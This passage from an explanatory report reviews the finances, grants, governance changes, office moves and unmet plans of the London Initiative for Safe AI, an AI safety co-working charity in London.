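| Core | The above, plus subsidised space for individual researchers and new organisations | $2.28 million | $19,000 |
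| Core + Fellowships | The above, plus LISA Research Fellowships | $3.74 million | $31,200 |

The cost per place is the yearly cost divided by 120, which assumes a full office. Wages and rent do not fall much when desks are empty, so with only 60 researchers the Basic budget would come to about $20,000 each. The average means little for the most expensive tier, because most of the extra money would go to a few people.

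The subsidies add $1.06 million, nearly doubling the Basic budget. This suggests that members would have paid for much of their own space under the Basic budget. LISA did not say how many people it would subsidise or how much it expected to collect in fees.

The fellowships add another $1.46 million. LISA assumed ten fellows at about $100,000 each, which leaves about $460,000 unexplained. The rest might be for research expenses, computing or staff to run the scheme, but the proposal only invites donors to ask for details. If it all went to the fellows, each would cost $146,000. A donor choosing between a LISA fellowship and a direct grant to the same researcher would want to know what the extra money covers.

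The fellowship figure also gives a rough way to judge whether the office is worth its price. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, a place costing $10,200 pays for itself when it makes that person about 10 per cent more productive, and a place costing $19,000 when the gain is 19 per cent. Sohaib Imran's estimate of nearly 50 per cent would justify either price, even if an ordinary office could have provided half of the benefit.

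### The money it received

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, another funder of AI safety work, paid for LISA's first six months. In asking for more, LISA said that long-term stability was very important to its members. Open Philanthropy has announced these four grants:

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | $237,000 | General support |
| Unclear | £640,000 ($821,248) over two years | A London co-working space |
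| July 2024 | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |

The last two dates come from Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). When it announced the £563,600 grant, Open Philanthropy also mentioned support in November 2023, presumably either the $237,000 grant or the two-year grant.

The four grants total about $3.44 million, less than LISA wanted for one year of its full plan. The July 2024 grant plus one year's share of the two-year grant would be about $1.15 million, just under the Basic budget. This is only a rough estimate of LISA's income that year, because the two-year grant may have covered a different period and Open Philanthropy did not say how long the general support was meant to last. Still, it helps explain why LISA kept charging its residents.

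It is unclear how much Lightspeed gave LISA. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pools recommendations for several donors, announced a $21.29 million round that included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants. LISA had also applied to that fund and was fundraising on Manifund, but it is unclear whether either effort raised any money.

### The first accounts

At the end of LISA's first period, on 30 June 2024, it had assets of £517,020 and debts of £213,990, according to Endole. That left net assets of £303,040. It had five employees.

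Only £25,770 of the assets was cash in the bank, enough for around ten days of the Basic budget, which comes to about £80,000 a month at the exchange rate in the proposal. The balance sheet shows that LISA had little cash to fall back on if a grant came late. However, the other assets may have included grant money LISA was still owed or rent it had paid in advance, and Open Philanthropy awarded the £563,600 grant the following month.

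These figures don't show how much LISA spent in its first period. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one day, and Endole lists LISA's turnover as unreported. The three budgets are the best public guide to its costs, although they describe what LISA wanted to do next.

### Fees and other shortcomings

LISA does not appear to have published a list of things that went wrong. The clearest criticism comes from an anonymous MATS scholar in the testimonials LISA published. The scholar thought that LISA's high fees put many people off and prevented "greater network effects".

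A network effect here means that each new member makes the office more useful to the others. Doubling an office from 60 people to 120 raises the number of possible pairs of collaborators about fourfold, from 1,770 to 7,140. Most of those pairs will never work together, but each new researcher might help the others with a problem. Someone deciding whether to pay for a desk has little reason to count that benefit to others. A high fee can therefore keep out a person whose presence would be worth more than the desk costs, especially if the desk would otherwise be empty.

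This is a good argument for subsidising places, as LISA wanted to do under its Core budget. The argument is weaker when the office is full, because lower fees would then only lengthen the queue.

The scholar gave no numbers, and LISA did not publish its rates with the announcement. LISA's offer to help people who could not afford its rates may have solved part of the problem, though only for those who asked. The scholar's complaint that LISA "currently has to charge" high fees was also convenient for LISA, which was using the testimonials to raise money that would have let it charge less.

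A commenter on the announcement who worked in AI policy thought LISA would have too few non-technical members if it wanted to reach policymakers. The commenter understood the share to be about 30 per cent, and argued that social and legal researchers are needed to present technical findings to governments realistically. LISA agreed that such researchers are valuable but said it had no fixed split between technical and non-technical members.

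Fox and colleagues did discuss future risks, including that the people and organisations LISA supported might do worse than expected. Their main answer was to support many different research agendas, which would be unlikely to all fail together. This does not improve the average project, so LISA relied on choosing its members well for that.

### New directors and a first chief executive

Three of LISA's directors, James Fox, Mike Brozowski and Christian Smith, resigned on 25 July 2024, less than a month after the first accounts closed. The company adopted new articles, the rules by which it is run, on the same day, according to the Charity Commission. It amended them before registering as a charity in January 2025.

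Fox and Brozowski resigned from the board but kept their jobs as research director and operations director, so there is no reason to suspect a falling-out. A charitable company's directors are its trustees, and English charities generally cannot pay their trustees a salary without special permission. Preparing for charity status would therefore explain why the two employees left the board, but not why Smith, who was unpaid, resigned.

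The trustees now include people from outside LISA's founding team. Charles Ciumei, a senior barrister, chairs the board, and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, who wrote one of the visitors' testimonials, is also a trustee. Ryan Kidd remains, but Smith has left, so MATS's leaders have less influence on the board. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, including Connor Campbell, who joined in 2026.

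LISA also began looking for a chief executive to lead five full-time staff. It offered a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, and possibly more for an exceptional candidate. Applications were due by 24 February 2025, although LISA's own copy of the advert lists the deadline as 28 February.

Under the advert on LessWrong, a reader was told that the role was new and that LISA had never had a chief executive, because Brozowski and Fox led it together. The reader replied that someone must have been running LISA and asked why it now wanted a boss, but seems to have received no answer.

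The advert suggests some reasons. The new chief executive would raise money, find more donors, develop other sources of income and choose between competing opportunities for growth. LISA wanted someone with experience raising money for charities, particularly from funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had good reason to want this, because one funder provided so much of its money. Fox had also directed ARENA's course in autumn 2024, so one of LISA's two leaders had other work. By December 2026, Krzysztof Bar was chief executive.

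### Larger offices

Fox and colleagues wrote in the announcement that LISA was moving to a larger office to meet its members' growing needs. LISA told a commenter that it would probably move to Old Street or Shoreditch within months. The area is close to the technology companies at King's Cross and has good access to the stations for Oxford, Cambridge and continental Europe.

LISA carried out this plan. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party* describes the moves from Moorgate to Whitechapel and then to Shoreditch, where LISA's office is at 25 Holywell Row. The exact date of the last move is unclear, but LISA was advertising jobs at Old Street by early 2025. LISA had changed its registered address to Old Bond Street in Mayfair in March 2024. That was probably only an address for official post, as BlueDot does not mention an office there.

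The Shoreditch office has since become too small as well. LISA has agreed to lease 82,000 square feet at King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). It will occupy six floors of the Reflector, a building on a life sciences campus called Tribeca, and expects to move in during 2027. Bar said the new office would have room for existing organisations and programmes and "for the ones that do not exist yet".

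JLL's *2-6 St. Pancras Way* estimates that 16,604 square feet of the same building would hold about 154 desks. At that density, LISA's space would hold around 760 desks, more than six times the 120 places in its 2024 budget. The real number could be much lower if LISA uses much of the space for events and meetings.

This is a big financial commitment for an organisation that had £303,040 in net assets in mid-2024. The rent is not public, but even at £50 per square foot, which would be cheap for a new building in King's Cross, it would be £4.1 million a year, more than three times the March 2025 grant. LISA will need much more money from donors, tenants or both. If it relies mainly on tenants, the earlier complaint about fees could return on a larger scale.

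### Fellowships and fiscal sponsorship

The LISA Research Fellowships were meant for people who had already shown they could do high-impact research, for example at MATS or during a doctorate. Each fellowship would last a year. Fellows would meet biweekly with the research director for criticism and advice, and report on their progress every three months.

LISA does not seem to have announced any fellows. The summary in its later strategy overview covers the office, programmes and events but does not mention fellowships. The most likely explanation is a lack of money. Ten fellows at $100,000 each would have taken about 60 per cent of the March 2025 grant, leaving too little for even the Basic budget. LISA may have supported a few researchers privately, or postponed the scheme.

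It is also unclear whether LISA ever acted as a fiscal sponsor or formally employed researchers on behalf of others, as it had planned. LISA became a charity after the first period, which may have made fiscal sponsorship easier because some donors can only give to charities or strongly prefer to. Without these services, a new organisation at LISA could still get a desk and useful contacts, but would have had to set up its own legal entity or find another sponsor.

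### Reviews of residents' impact

LISA promised to review its residents' impact. It also planned to collect views on which areas of AI safety research were most useful, and to change whom it supported accordingly.

No results of the reviews appear to be public. LISA had not promised to publish them and may well have used them privately to decide who should stay. Reviews of individual people would also have been awkward to publish. But LISA could have released totals, such as how many residents had left for safety jobs or how many projects had produced a paper. This was probably practical, since ARENA has published similar reports on several of its courses at LISA.

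### The two-year vision

By about early 2026, LISA also hoped to become a premier research centre, help its member organisations mature, see former residents in key positions, advance new research agendas, and bring new people and organisations into the field. It set no numerical targets for these aims, so it is hard to say whether it met them.

The last aim has the best evidence. ARENA and LASR Labs trained several groups at LISA, and Catalyze Impact helped new organisations get started. The programmes did most of that work, but LISA provided the space.

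Some member organisations have clearly matured. BlueDot started with only a handful of people at Moorgate, and after three years in LISA's offices it was opening its own office in San Francisco. But it was sending most of its staff there, which counts somewhat against LISA's argument that London is an ideal base. It is uncertain how much LISA contributed to BlueDot's growth, since interest in AI safety was rising everywhere.

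LISA expected that some of its former residents would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, but it does not seem to have published evidence of this. It is also unclear whether any new research agenda began in its office after early 2024.
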